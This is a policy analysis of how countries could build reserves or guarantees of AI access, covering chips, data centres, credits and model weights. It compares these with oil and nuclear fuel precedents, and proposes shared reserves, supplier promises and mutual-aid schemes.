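Uranium and oil make good reserves for three reasons. They store well, so a government can leave crude in a salt cavern for decades and still sell it. One unit can replace another, within limits. They also work without the seller's cooperation, so an exporter can refuse to send the next cargo but can't stop a customer from burning the oil it already has. Most AI goods, by contrast, either age quickly or stop working when the seller withdraws.

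### Chips in a warehouse

A stored chip hardly wears out, but it loses value because newer chips do more for the same money. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, added up the computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and divided it by what buyers spent. Performance per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years (uncertainty range 1.4 to 2.3 years).

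If a reserve costs *V*₀ and its value halves every *T* years, its value after *t* years is

V(t) = V₀ × 2^(−t/T)

With *T* at 1.7 years, chips bought for $1 billion could be replaced with new ones of equal performance for about $665 million after one year and $442 million after two. Using Epoch's full range for *T*, the replacement cost after two years could be from about $370 million to $550 million. A government that wanted its stock always to match what $1 billion of new chips could do would have to spend roughly $335 million a year on additions.

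The losses would come unevenly. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A government that filled its warehouse just before a new generation came out would lose much more than the formula's estimate.

In a shortage it would lose less value. Epoch estimates that a new H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023, cost $30,000 that year and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of 13 percent when the formula would have predicted more than half. The hourly price of a one-year H100 rental then rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. SemiAnalysis arranges some of these rentals itself, but CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) also finds that H100s rented for more in 2026 than several years earlier. Chip makers had invested too little in 2023 and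 2024, and a new factory takes two to four years to build.

The shortage has also changed opinions on how long AI chips stay useful. In 2025 financial analysts argued that six years was too long for cloud companies to spread the cost of their chips over. Since then some customers have renewed H100 contracts through 2028, and Meta has decided to keep some older data centres running longer than planned because it cannot get enough new servers. A government could therefore expect at least five years of useful work from a chip, but it should not expect the high prices to last that long. The chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, thinks supply could meet demand in 2027, though his counterpart at the memory maker SK Hynix thinks the memory shortage could continue until 2030.

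Stockpiled chips may become outdated faster for some kinds of work than for others. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. If newer hardware accounts for most of the difference, a stock of old chips would fall behind faster at running agents than in raw performance, but if better software accounts for it, old chips might also benefit.

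Chips are also less interchangeable than barrels of oil. Software written for Nvidia's chips may run badly on Google's, and Epoch warns that a chip's performance in practice can differ substantially from its specifications. The best chip depends on the type of work. SemiAnalysis finds that some large models run best on the newest Nvidia systems, while the H100 can still be the best value for training.

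The bigger problem with a warehouse is that the chips in it are unusable without servers, network equipment, power, cooling, software and trained staff. A very large data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so stored chips could not have helped anyone during the 18-day suspension of Fable 5 unless a building was ready for them. They make more sense as spares for a data centre that is already running, which they could keep going for a few years after a supplier state stopped granting export licences.

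A seller cannot remotely take back a boxed chip, but it can refuse repairs and software updates. The supplier state can also use future shipments as leverage, as the United States does in its November 2026 rule on data centres with large Chinese customers.

### Working data centres and prepaid credits

A working data centre avoids the delay but needs electricity and staff all the time, and its chips age at the same rate. It also needs a model to run. A country that owned the data centre and all its chips would still have lost Fable 5 in June, because Anthropic held the weights. The operator, the host government or the power company can stop the machines. If an American company operates the site, as at Stargate UAE, it could also be subject to US government orders.

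Prepaid credits entitle the holder to use someone else's machines. A new company, National Compute, recently planned to give the Trump administration $100 million of credits for scientific research, according to Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*. The recipients can spend the credits on computing but cannot exchange them for cash.

Credits don't become outdated as chips do, because the provider replaces its own hardware. But they are usually denominated in dollars, so they buy less computing when prices rise. IntuitionLabs reports that Amazon's price for prepaid H100 time rose from $5.19 an hour in August 2026 to $5.97 in October. At those prices, $100 million would have bought 19.3 million hours in August and 16.8 million in October. A government would do better with a contract for a fixed number of hours, since a reserve shouldn't shrink when computing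 becomes scarce.

OpenAI sells something closer to this under the name Guaranteed Capacity. Customers commit for one to three years and get larger discounts for larger yearly commitments. They can move their spending among OpenAI's models and partner cloud companies, according to Mediafax's *„Războiul” din inteligența artificială se mută în infrastructură*. This is useful protection against a shortage, but it would not protect a foreign customer against an order like the one of June 2026, which the seller would have to obey.

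### Model weights

A copy of a model's weights is the cheapest of these goods to store, since it is a file. It doesn't decay, and nobody can switch it off remotely if the holder also controls the chips it runs on. Using the weights requires those chips, along with software, staff and occasional security fixes.

Weights become outdated as better models appear. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that seventeen models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. This count somewhat exaggerates the turnover, because Epoch treats any model with a higher score as the new leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

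The size of the improvements matters more than the number of leaders. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, it then jumped from 166 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 to 174 with Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Epoch sometimes revises old scores, so part of the jump may not be real. If most of it is, a copy of Astra stored in September would have fallen half a year behind in about two months.

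Prices give another estimate of how fast model weights lose value. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In the formula above, that makes *T* between 3.6 and 5.2 months. If rights to a model are worth $1 billion today, they would be worth $100 million to $200 million after a year and $10 million to $40 million after two. This is only a rough guide, because the paper measured what it costs to run models, and cheaper chips account for part of the fall.

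These figures describe a calm market in which the buyer could choose a newer model, an option it would not have in a cut-off. A ministry could keep using a stored model to translate documents for years without the translations getting worse. An outdated model is more dangerous in cybersecurity, where attackers may be using a newer one.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download for free, also limit the value of a stored copy of a closed model. They have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and by six or seven months in cybersecurity, according to a later Epoch estimate. A stored copy would therefore outperform them for only about that long, and then the holder would need a newer one. A government that refuses to use Chinese models would get more from a stored copy, because many of the strongest open-weight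 models are Chinese.

A reserve of closed models would need the consent of their makers, and probably that of the supplier state.

### Access to a developer's service

A customer that pays for access to a developer's service stores nothing. In ordinary times this is the most convenient arrangement, because the customer needs little more than an account and an internet connection, the developer maintains the machines, and switching to each new model is easy. But the developer or its government can end the service within hours, and a reserve is supposed to protect against that risk.

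| Good | What the buyer holds | How it ages | What else it needs | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in storage | Processors | Value halves in about 1.7 years; slower in a shortage | Servers, a building, power, cooling, software, staff | Nobody directly; the supplier can refuse updates, repairs and replacements |
| Running data centre | Machines ready for work | Same as chips | Constant power and cooling, staff, a model | The operator, the power company, the host government |
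| Prepaid credits | A claim on a provider | Buy less computing when prices rise | A provider with free capacity | The provider or its government |
| Model weights | A file | New leader about every seven weeks; open models catch up in about four months | Chips, power, software, staff | Nobody remotely, if the holder also controls the chips |
| Developer's service | A contract | The developer keeps it up to date | An account and a connection | The developer or its government, within hours |

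Model weights and a data centre under the holder's control are together the closest AI equivalent to an oil reserve. A country with both could keep running a slightly old model after a cut-off, for as long as its chips lasted.

### Idle machines or a right to displace others

A chip can perform only so many operations per second, so if it is idle on Monday, it cannot do twice as much on Tuesday to catch up. The only way to save computing is to do the work early and keep the result. A model's weights, for example, preserve the work of training. But a country cannot run its inference in advance, since it doesn't yet know what it will want to ask.

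A reserve of computing capacity must therefore be either machines kept idle for emergencies or a right to take over machines that others are using. Suppose Corvia, the invented country from the oil and gas examples, wants 10,000 H100s available at any time.

Corvia could rent 10,000 H100s and leave them unused. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour per chip, this would cost $206 million a year. Building might be cheaper. The New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. That is $50,000 for each H100 equivalent, or $500 million for Corvia's reserve. Spread over five years, this is $100 million a year, before interest, staff and electricity. A small site would probably cost more per chip. The reserve would need about 16 megawatts when running.

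Corvia could instead pay a cloud company for the right to displace its customers in an emergency. Those customers would want a discount for accepting the risk, and covering a 10 percent discount would cost Corvia about $21 million a year. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that Corvia needs the machines for 30 days, and that it then pays $5.97 an hour, Amazon's October price. That adds an average of $2 million a year, for a total of about $23 million. If customers wanted a 30 percent discount, the total would be about $64 million, still well below the cost of idle machines.

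| Corvia's reserve of 10,000 H100s | Approximate yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Rented and left idle | $206 million |
| Built and left idle, over five years | $100 million, plus interest, staff and power |
| Right to displace others, 10 percent discount | $23 million |
| Right to displace others, 30 percent discount | $64 million |

The discounts and the chance of an emergency are invented, and the result depends most on the discount. Some customers, such as a company training a model, would accept a small discount because they can save their progress and resume a month later. A hospital that uses a model to answer doctors' questions might refuse any discount, however large, because it would lose the service at once.

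In 2026, keeping machines idle in a reserve also meant withholding chips that other users wanted. SemiAnalysis found that spring that cloud companies had no H100s or other main Nvidia chips left to rent on demand. A government buying for a reserve at such a time would push up the price for everyone, as Germany did when it filled its gas stores in 2022.

The cheaper right is also weaker. Corvia can enforce it only against data centres on its own territory, because a foreign government might want the machines on its soil for itself. A cloud company could also sell the same right to several governments and be unable to honour it if they all claimed it at once.

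Corvia could avoid much of the waste by lending its machines to researchers and taking them back in an emergency. CNAS reports that rising prices threaten to shut researchers out of the market, and that the American programme that gives them computing access has just $30 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Researchers who borrowed Corvia's machines would lose some weeks of work in an emergency, but the rest of the time they could use chips they could not otherwise afford. Corvia would also have trained staff who used the reserve every day.

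### OpenAI's comparison with the petroleum reserve

On 26 May 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress to ask for "strategic compute", which he defines as a dedicated, ready supply of chips, data centres, energy infrastructure and technical operators (Lehane, 2026). He compares it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve but acknowledges that they differ.

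His argument is mainly about speed. New models appear every few months, but installing new computing capacity takes much longer, so a government that waits until it needs a model will not have the machines to run it. He gives the example of Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose Venado supercomputer could run OpenAI's o3 model because it was already installed. The example also shows how fast weights age, since the laboratory announced the project on 28 August 2025, three weeks after OpenAI released the more capable GPT-5.

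The comparison with oil is loose. The petroleum reserve stands mostly unused until an emergency, when the government sells the oil to whoever pays, whereas strategic compute would serve only the US government, presumably every day. Lehane writes of supporting allies, but the proposal gives them no right to use the machines. It also doesn't specify the reserve's size or what would trigger its use. Lehane wants the capacity to be "refreshable", so he evidently expects the chips to age. He does not discuss an interruption of TSMC's production in Taiwan, which would be the closest equivalent to an oil embargo. Spare chips already in the United States would be valuable then, and a proposal based on that risk would resemble the petroleum reserve more closely.

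OpenAI would gain from the plan because government machines need models, which it sells. At about the same time, it began to offer companies Guaranteed Capacity, which would give it predictable revenue to fund more data centres, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will now let your company pay to ensure 'guaranteed capacity'*. That does not mean the shortage is imaginary, since *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) had already named classified computing and slow procurement among the obstacles to the government's use of AI. Given OpenAI's interest, though, Congress would have good reason to ask for machines that can run any company's models, which would also make the reserve less dependent on a single developer.

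### Calling up commercial data centres

Major Katherine Carroll of the US Space Force opposes filling classified data centres with spare chips. In her opinion article *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (QOSHE, 2026), she argues that such a stockpile would sit idle between crises, compete with companies for scarce chips and might still be too small for a conflict with China. She would rather the military borrowed some of companies' AI hardware, on which they spent an estimated $320 billion in 2025.

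Carroll's model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which lets the military use commercial aircraft in an emergency without owning them. Under conditions set in advance, the military would temporarily run classified work in commercial data centres. Software would control access to the data and ensure that nothing remained afterwards. Google Cloud already protects sensitive but unclassified government information in this way. Current rules require classified work to stay in separate, government-controlled facilities, so Carroll also wants the government to fund research on the necessary controls.

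She concedes that software controls are not foolproof and that foreign nationals may work in commercial data centres. She thinks the risk could be worth taking if it meant retraining an important model in days instead of weeks. The military would have to test this before a crisis, because it could not quickly prepare a commercial site for classified data.

The Corvia example suggests that the economics support her argument, but she does not say which customers would have to give up computing capacity or what they would be paid. Foreign customers might be the easiest to displace if the Pentagon had first claim on American cloud companies. A plan to make computing more dependable for the American military could therefore make it less so for those companies' other customers, and give them another reason to build their own capacity.

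### A reserve of ordinary chips

Newkirk (2025), in *An “Open Foundational” Chip Design Standard and Buyers’ Group*, proposes that the United States stockpile the cheap chips that supply power, read sensors and control motors in almost all electronic equipment. A few companies, concentrated in China, make most of them. During the pandemic, car makers left unfinished vehicles on their lots because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars or less. CNAS cites an estimate that the shortage cost the industry $210 billion in 2021.

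A stockpile of car chips would be hard to use today because the chips are not interchangeable. A circuit board built for a chip with 8 pins cannot take one with 12, even if the difference has no effect on how the car performs. So a product may depend on a single supplier even though many companies make similar parts.

Newkirk would address this before buying anything:

1. Companies in industries such as computing, cars and communications form a voluntary buyers' group and identify the chips they all need.
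2. They agree on standard designs and commit to using them in a share of their future products.
3. Congress authorises the Commerce Department to buy these chips for a reserve every year, for around five years or more, so that manufacturers can justify building new capacity.

The reserve would support essential government and public services in a crisis and could help companies through a shortage. Newkirk suggests adding more advanced parts later, such as high-capacity memory.

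Of the three proposals, this one is most like an oil reserve. Many of these chips gain nothing from smaller transistors, so a stock of them would lose value far more slowly than a stock of H100s. They work without further help from the seller, and the standard would make them interchangeable. They are also cheap compared with the damage a shortage can do, which makes a reserve especially worthwhile as insurance.

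The plan could still fail at the start. Newkirk acknowledges that companies may think their special designs give them an advantage, or that different industries may have few chips in common. Subsidised Chinese producers might also undercut new factories. For a country worried about AI, the reserve would cover only some of the supporting parts in a data centre and no AI processors. A similar standard for AI processors would be much harder to agree on, because their makers compete on the features it would have to make uniform.

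## How a guarantee of AI access could be designed

The United States runs two programmes to spread its AI among friendly countries, but neither appears to promise supply to any buyer.

### What the American programmes offer

Pax Silica is a declaration on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed it in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica timeline*. By then, 35 countries had signed a separate statement on widening access to AI. The pact aims partly to let "aligned nations" develop and use such technology at scale, as The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies central to global AI* reports. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers call it a "club" whose members could control chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

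These descriptions include no quantity, trigger or remedy. Membership gave little protection in 2026. The June order made no exception for the founding members' citizens, and the November chip licences apply to Singapore, one of the seven.

The second programme helps sellers. The US International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* invites groups of companies to offer complete packages of American AI. An approved package may get diplomatic support, faster licence reviews and referrals for financing. The Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* lists similar benefits, all for the companies. A buyer might get its chips sooner, but none of these benefits would stop the US government from cutting off the supply later.

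The International Trade Administration accepted proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026, and the order against Anthropic's models came during that period. Kerry points out that it is hard to export the full range of American AI while refusing foreigners the most advanced models.

### Academic proposals for shared access

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and leading companies jointly pay for the largest training runs. Members could then send requests to a central service, or the project could send the model's weights to a licensed company or agency in each country to run under supervision. Belfield compares this to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations while inspectors watch for diversion.

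The second option would protect a buyer much better, because the model would already be in the country. But Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions and to notify or consult allies. The allies' leverage would come from what they contribute, such as Dutch chip-making equipment and Taiwanese factories, and from their freedom to leave.

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) also draw on nuclear fuel supply in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, which describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would buy or develop advanced AI and give its members access. Their models include the IAEA fuel bank, which they cite as an organisation that holds a dangerous technology, and Gavi, which funds vaccination in poor countries. Access could be a reward for joining an agreement to regulate AI more strictly or limit its military use. They warn that the most useful systems may also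 be the most dangerous to share, and that many countries lack the infrastructure and training to benefit from access alone.

Other proposals borrow mainly from nuclear inspection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes an international body to check how countries use AI chips. Countries that comply could use "governed compute pools", but they could lose access for serious or repeated violations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a related plan called Chips for Peace, modelled on Eisenhower's 1953 proposal. Participating states would regulate advanced AI, share its benefits, and restrict chip sales to states that stayed out.

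In most of these plans access is a reward, so somebody must be able to withdraw it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, discuss one option that would limit this power. To keep any one country from getting too far ahead in AI, states would be required or expected to share leading models, perhaps at a market price. The recipient could run its copy privately, and the provider could not take it back. The idea comes from work on verification and the balance of power, not fuel supply, but it is closer to what an importer worried about losing access needs. It depends on secure chips that were still only a proposal when they wrote.

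### Three possible designs

The fuel and oil precedents suggest three kinds of guarantee of AI access. The table describes each in terms of the six parts of a supply scheme. The numbers in the triggers below are only suggestions.

| | Shared reserve | Supplier state's promise | Mutual aid among buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good held | Data centres and licensed models | None; the promise covers existing contracts | Part of each member's own capacity |
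| Trigger | An essential service stops and no adequate substitute is available | The government interrupts a contract | A member suddenly loses a fifth of its capacity |
| Eligibility condition | Security checks and limits on use | The same | The same, plus a pledge of capacity |
| Custody | A joint body, outside the main supplier states | The developer | Each member |
| Finance | Yearly fees, plus a charge for use | Little cost unless the government breaks the promise | The borrower pays a price agreed in advance |
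| Sharing rule | Essential services first, then in proportion to fees | Equal percentage cuts for foreign and domestic customers | In proportion to each member's loss |

### A shared reserve of computing and models

Members would own data centres together and store licensed models there, much as the IAEA owns uranium in Kazakhstan. A usable trigger might read:

> A member may draw on the reserve if a foreign AI service on its agreed list of essential services has been unavailable or much worse than usual for 48 hours, and nobody offers a comparable service for less than twice the old price. The member must also have paid its bills and followed the conditions of use.

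The member would not have to prove why the service had stopped, which Japan would have struggled to do in 2010, when China denied halting rare earth shipments. The price limit would also settle whether a very expensive offer means the market is still working, which the IAEA bank's criteria leave open. The reserve's staff would decide within a day whether to release supplies, and members could stop a release only by special majority, as in the IEA's original sharing system.

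Models would be harder to secure than machines. Their developers, and probably the supplier state, would have to license them before any emergency and give up the right to withdraw them. The IAEA's staff similarly insisted on uranium free of suppliers' conditions. The US government seems unlikely to agree to this for a new model that is good at finding security flaws. It might agree for a model several months old, but open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so the guarantee may add little.

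The reserve could therefore begin with open-weight models, which need no new permission. It would add closed models where they were clearly better, for example in cybersecurity. Computing capacity would then be the main expense. By the earlier estimate for Corvia, a reserve of 10,000 H100s would cost each of five members about $20 million a year, before interest, staff and power. But if all five needed the reserve at once, each would get only 2,000 chips. Members would also still depend on foreign companies for repairs and replacements.

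Members would have to accept some limits on use. Belfield says the licensed operators in his plan would need monitoring to stop them from copying the model or retraining it for dangerous purposes. Gomes cites an experiment in which retraining a model on ten examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to compromise its safety training. The reserve should therefore answer members' requests without giving them the weights of closed models. It would also have to protect those weights from foreign intelligence services, which Belfield thought no AI company could do in 2024.

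A guarantee of AI access should not require members to stop training their own models, since a similar demand turned many importers against nuclear fuel guarantees. The body running the guarantee should also approve members in advance, which the IAEA fuel bank does not do.

### A supplier state's promise not to interrupt

Britain's promise not to interrupt enrichment contracts for political reasons is the precedent here. An American version for AI could say:

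> The government will not cause a provider to end, suspend or weaken a service that an approved customer already has under contract, whether by an order, a licence decision or a private request. It may suspend a model for safety reasons for up to 14 days, but only if a suitable earlier model stays available and the government applies the same rule to its own citizens and organisations.

The June 2026 order would have broken this promise, because it barred only foreign nationals. The government's decision two weeks later to let American organisations back in first would have broken it too.

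The promise would cost little and could cover customers of any size. It would exclude early access to new models, such as the British testing that the White House reportedly interrupted. Approved customers would have to protect their accounts, check who was using them and avoid reselling access to buyers under American sanctions.

Its main weakness is that the customer has to trust the government it fears. A financial penalty would help, such as having to pay the customer's cost of moving to another provider. Gomes goes further and argues that no single government should be able to switch off chips remotely. Applied to models, that principle would give other countries a veto over American safety decisions, which Washington would almost certainly refuse. Washington might accept a panel that reviewed its decisions quickly and could award compensation.

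### When a provider withdraws a model for safety reasons

A safety withdrawal should count as a disruption in all three designs, because a hospital loses the same service whatever the reason. But the customer should get a different model instead of a copy of the suspect one. In June 2026 the replacement could have been Opus 4.8, which stayed available anyway.

A small panel of government testers from several countries, including the supplier state, could examine the evidence within 72 hours. The suspect model would stay off during the review. If the panel found no serious danger, the supplier would have to restore the service or pay compensation, and a shared reserve could run its own copy of the model.

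If the supplier state refuses to show foreign testers a flaw that attackers could exploit, the panel could let the suspension run for the 14 days the promise allows and treat any extension as a breach. This would give the state limited time to act on secret evidence.

If a developer delayed a new model, that would not count as a disruption, because no customer would lose access they already had. Under such a guarantee, Anthropic could still have spent four extra months building safeguards for Mythos.

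### Mutual aid among buyers

Buyers could also help one another without the supplier state's involvement. Each would let the others use part of its data centres in an emergency, under a trigger such as this:

> A member may ask for help if it has lost at least 20 percent of its usual computing capacity for 24 hours because of events outside its control. The other members must provide their pledged capacity within a day, for up to 90 days.

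Suppose five members each have 100 units of capacity and pledge 10 percent of it. If one loses 60 units, it has 40 left. The other four send 10 each, which brings it up to 80.

| Members that lose 60 units | Help available | Help for each affected member | Capacity of each afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 30 | 15 | 55 |
| 3 | 20 | 7 | 47 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 42.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

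If all five lose 60 units to the same order, each has 40 left and nothing to share. The IEA's formula can still help when every importer loses supply, because members have stored oil, but nobody can store computing capacity.

Members would therefore gain most from partners with different suppliers, but these are hard to find because so many government-backed data centres use Nvidia chips. Mutual aid is better suited to local events, such as the Iranian strikes that damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, or a licence refusal aimed at one country. If a supplier withdrew a model but left the machines running, extra capacity would help only if the members had another model to run on it.

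In the earlier example from the duplication model, a guarantee had to avert at least 40 percent of the expected loss to make importing cheaper than building. Mutual aid averts two-thirds of the loss when one member is hit (40 of the 60 units) and none when all members are hit. If these are the only two cases, mutual aid averts 40 percent of the expected loss only if at least three in five interruptions affect a single member.

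Members should also agree on prices before they need help. Disputes over compensation held up the EU's gas-sharing agreements. A country lending computing capacity would have to interrupt its own users, so it should know in advance which users those would be and how much they would be paid.

### The objection that AI has nothing like enriched uranium

Critics doubt that nuclear arrangements are a useful guide to AI. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) calls the two "very different types of technology". According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), the comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

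One reason for doubt is that inspectors can count and weigh uranium, while a model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Hatz reviewed 43 works on the comparison and found this difficulty cited repeatedly. Gomes likens model weights to encryption software, which the United States failed to contain with export controls in the 1990s.

Belfield replies that advanced AI depends on chips, which are a scarce physical input. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the sensitive goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear export rules, has between 6 and 59. The most advanced AI chips are also only about one in 400,000 of all chips, so governments could control them without restricting ordinary electronics.

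This reply is convincing for training the largest models, though Belfield concedes that it would weaken if better methods greatly reduced the computing power needed. It is less convincing for existing models. Hatz notes that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel, and that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

Concentrated chip supply helps supplier states attach conditions to chips, but it also leaves buyers with few independent companies to turn to when one government stops supply. Belfield sees the difficulty of stockpiling chips as an advantage, because a country that breaks the rules will soon feel the loss of new ones. But a country that has followed the rules and fears an unfair cut-off can't easily stockpile chips to protect itself either.

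### Which motives a guarantee could remove

A guarantee can ease a buyer's fear of losing access only if the buyer believes it. Kerry describes distrust of American technology, companies and government as a leading reason for national AI projects. After the Snowden leaks, the Obama administration declassified documents and added safeguards for foreigners, but Europe's highest court still struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. An American promise about AI could meet similar doubts. A reserve outside American territory would be more convincing, especially if it already held the models.

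Privacy is a separate motive. A government may want to keep medical or military records away from foreign companies even if it never expects them to cut off service. Running a model on the country's own machines can protect those records, but a promise of uninterrupted service does not. A shared reserve could also help if members trusted the joint body and the host country with their data.

A guarantee would do little to deter countries from AI projects they pursue as industrial policy. A project to build a domestic AI industry or preserve a national language may well be worth its cost even without any threat of a cut-off. In the earlier example, a project worth $0.3 billion a year in ordinary times went ahead unless the guarantee averted more than 70 percent of the expected loss. Mutual aid with a 10 percent pledge could not avert that much, even if every interruption hit only one member.

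Mutual aid would not discourage countries from building data centres either, since a country needs one to join. It could reduce how much spare capacity each country builds. Alone, each of the five members would need 60 spare units to withstand the loss in the example, or 300 in total. If each pledged 15 units, or 75 in total, the other four could fully cover any one member's loss.

If a guarantee prevents any duplicated work, it will most likely be the training of models from scratch, since fear of losing access is one reason countries do it. But some governments pay for this training even though they could download open-weight models. They may be unwilling to use Chinese open-weight models, or may need a model closer to the frontier for cybersecurity, and a shared reserve could help with both. Other governments want local expertise or a model that handles their language well, and they would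 probably keep training their own even if they trusted the guarantee.

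## Whether diverse markets protect buyers better than guarantees

Some economists think importers of a widely traded good need neither a guarantee nor their own industry, because a market with many sellers already protects them. They have developed this argument most fully for oil, in studies published by the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets.

### The case for relying on markets

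An exporter can refuse to sell to one country, but it can't control where oil goes after it leaves port. If Arab producers sell to Europe instead of the United States, Europe's former suppliers have oil to sell to the Americans. *The Case against the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (Taylor and Van Doren 2005) cites economists who found that the 1973 embargo did little more than raise some transport costs. The accompanying production cuts were more serious because they left less oil for everyone.

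When total supply falls, the price rises until people want no more oil than there is. Drivers use less, traders sell from their tanks and other producers pump more. Gholz and Press (2007), in *Energy Alarmism*, measured how quickly this happened in five political disruptions. The market recovered quickly in four of them:

| Disruption | Oil lost at first (million barrels a day) | World output recovered after | Price back near its earlier level after |
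|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian strikes, 1978 | Nearly 5 | 6 months | Hardly changed |
| Iran–Iraq War, 1980 | 3.4 | 5 months | About 18 months |
| Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, 1990 | 5.3 | 4 months | 8 months |
| Venezuelan strikes, 2002–03 | 2.3 | 3 months | 5 months |

The exception was the collapse of Iran's oil industry in 1979. Companies added to their stocks that year because they feared worse to come, which made the shortage more severe.

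Gholz and Press also argue that relying on markets creates spare capacity. Producers have a reason to keep extra wells ready, and oil companies have a reason to fill their tanks, if they expect to sell at a high price during a disruption. A large public reserve weakens that incentive.

### Do public stocks replace private ones?

Private companies held about 4.8 billion barrels of oil worldwide at the end of 2004, according to Taylor and Van Doren, compared with 1.5 billion in public reserves. If companies expect a government release to lower the price, they will store less themselves. If they store 30 fewer barrels for every 100 the government adds, the country gains only 70. At $70 per public barrel, each barrel gained then costs $100. Taylor and Van Doren estimated that the American reserve had cost taxpayers $65 to $80 a barrel in 2004 prices, without counting any displacement of private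 storage. They acknowledged that nobody knew how large that displacement was.

Later research confirms that displacement happens. *Testing substitution between private and public storage in the U.S. oil market* (Scheitrum, Carter and Jaffe, 2017) examined how private stocks changed after presidential announcements about the reserve and found "significant substitution". *Does Drawing Down the U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve Help Stabilize Oil Prices?* (Kilian and Zhou, 2019) found that companies tended to store more oil after a release, partly offsetting it in the short run.

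Kilian and Zhou estimate that the releases still lowered the oil price by $2 a barrel after the invasion of Kuwait, $3 after Hurricane Katrina and $12 during the Libyan crisis of 2011. Displacement therefore weakens a public reserve but doesn't make it useless. However, these estimates cover the months after a release and don't show how much more companies would have stored over the decades without the reserve.

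### What companies leave out

A company that sells stored oil in an emergency helps lower the price for everyone, but nobody pays it for that benefit, so it stores less than would be best for the country as a whole. Competition adds to the problem. The Tony Blair Institute's *Beyond Hormuz* (2026) points out that a firm with a costly buffer can lose business to a rival that has none.

Taylor and Van Doren reply that if private stocks are too small, the government should subsidise them instead of buying its own oil. Brookings' *Drawing Down the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* similarly suggests that the government pay companies to hold more oil or require them to. Neither approach settles who decides when to sell, and in 1979 companies were buying when the market needed them to sell. But governments can also be slow. Taylor and Van Doren complain that the United States waited five months after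 Iraq invaded Kuwait before releasing much oil. That objection is weaker now, since IEA members agreed on their 2026 release within two weeks of the outbreak of war.

The 2026 emergency offers support for both diverse markets and guarantees. The Tony Blair Institute concludes that governments, or institutions they built, had financed every buffer that mattered. Its list of five buffers is less one-sided, because it includes well-developed oil markets and Iran's need to export. The list also includes Chinese stocks, but the institute says China drew mostly on commercial oil and hardly touched its strategic reserve. In *Crude Calculations*, Vaitheeswaran adds that the market was well supplied when the war began, with a projected surplus of nearly 4 million barrels a day for the year. He gives much of the credit to lower demand, especially in China.

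However, the market did not replace the lost oil as quickly as in earlier shocks. The Cato Institute's *Energy Security* states that other supplies made up for every major oil shock of the past four decades within six months. From March to September 2026, the first seven months of the war, world supply averaged 8 million barrels a day below its level a year earlier. In a later article, Gholz and Press had listed a blockage of the Strait of Hormuz among the few events that markets could not easily absorb. The Gulf has many oil producers, but most ship through the strait.

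Even a market that works well protects a buyer's access to oil but not the price it pays. Brookings' *From chokepoint to crisis* (2026) notes that the United States faced the same price shock as everyone else, although it is the world's largest producer. For poor countries, a high enough price can mean losing access. Bangladesh asked for offers of liquefied natural gas (LNG) on 1 March and received none, and by mid-March a cargo cost almost three times the January price. The government shut four of its five state fertiliser plants for at least two weeks in the middle of the rice season. Pakistan had signed long-term contracts to avoid such prices, but it bought about 90 percent of its LNG from Qatar and received nothing under the contracts once Qatar's state company declared force majeure.

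### When diversity protects a buyer

Having several suppliers helps if the remaining ones can expand before the buyer runs out, if the buyer can use what they sell, and if no single government can stop them all.

| Good | Independent suppliers | Time to expand | Ease of switching | One government in control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | Many, though many depend on Hormuz | Months, if wells and routes are available | Easy, within the limits of refineries | No |
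| Gas in Europe, 2022 | One dominant pipeline exporter; several LNG sellers | Months for spare LNG, years for new plants | Requires import terminals | Russia, for its pipeline gas |
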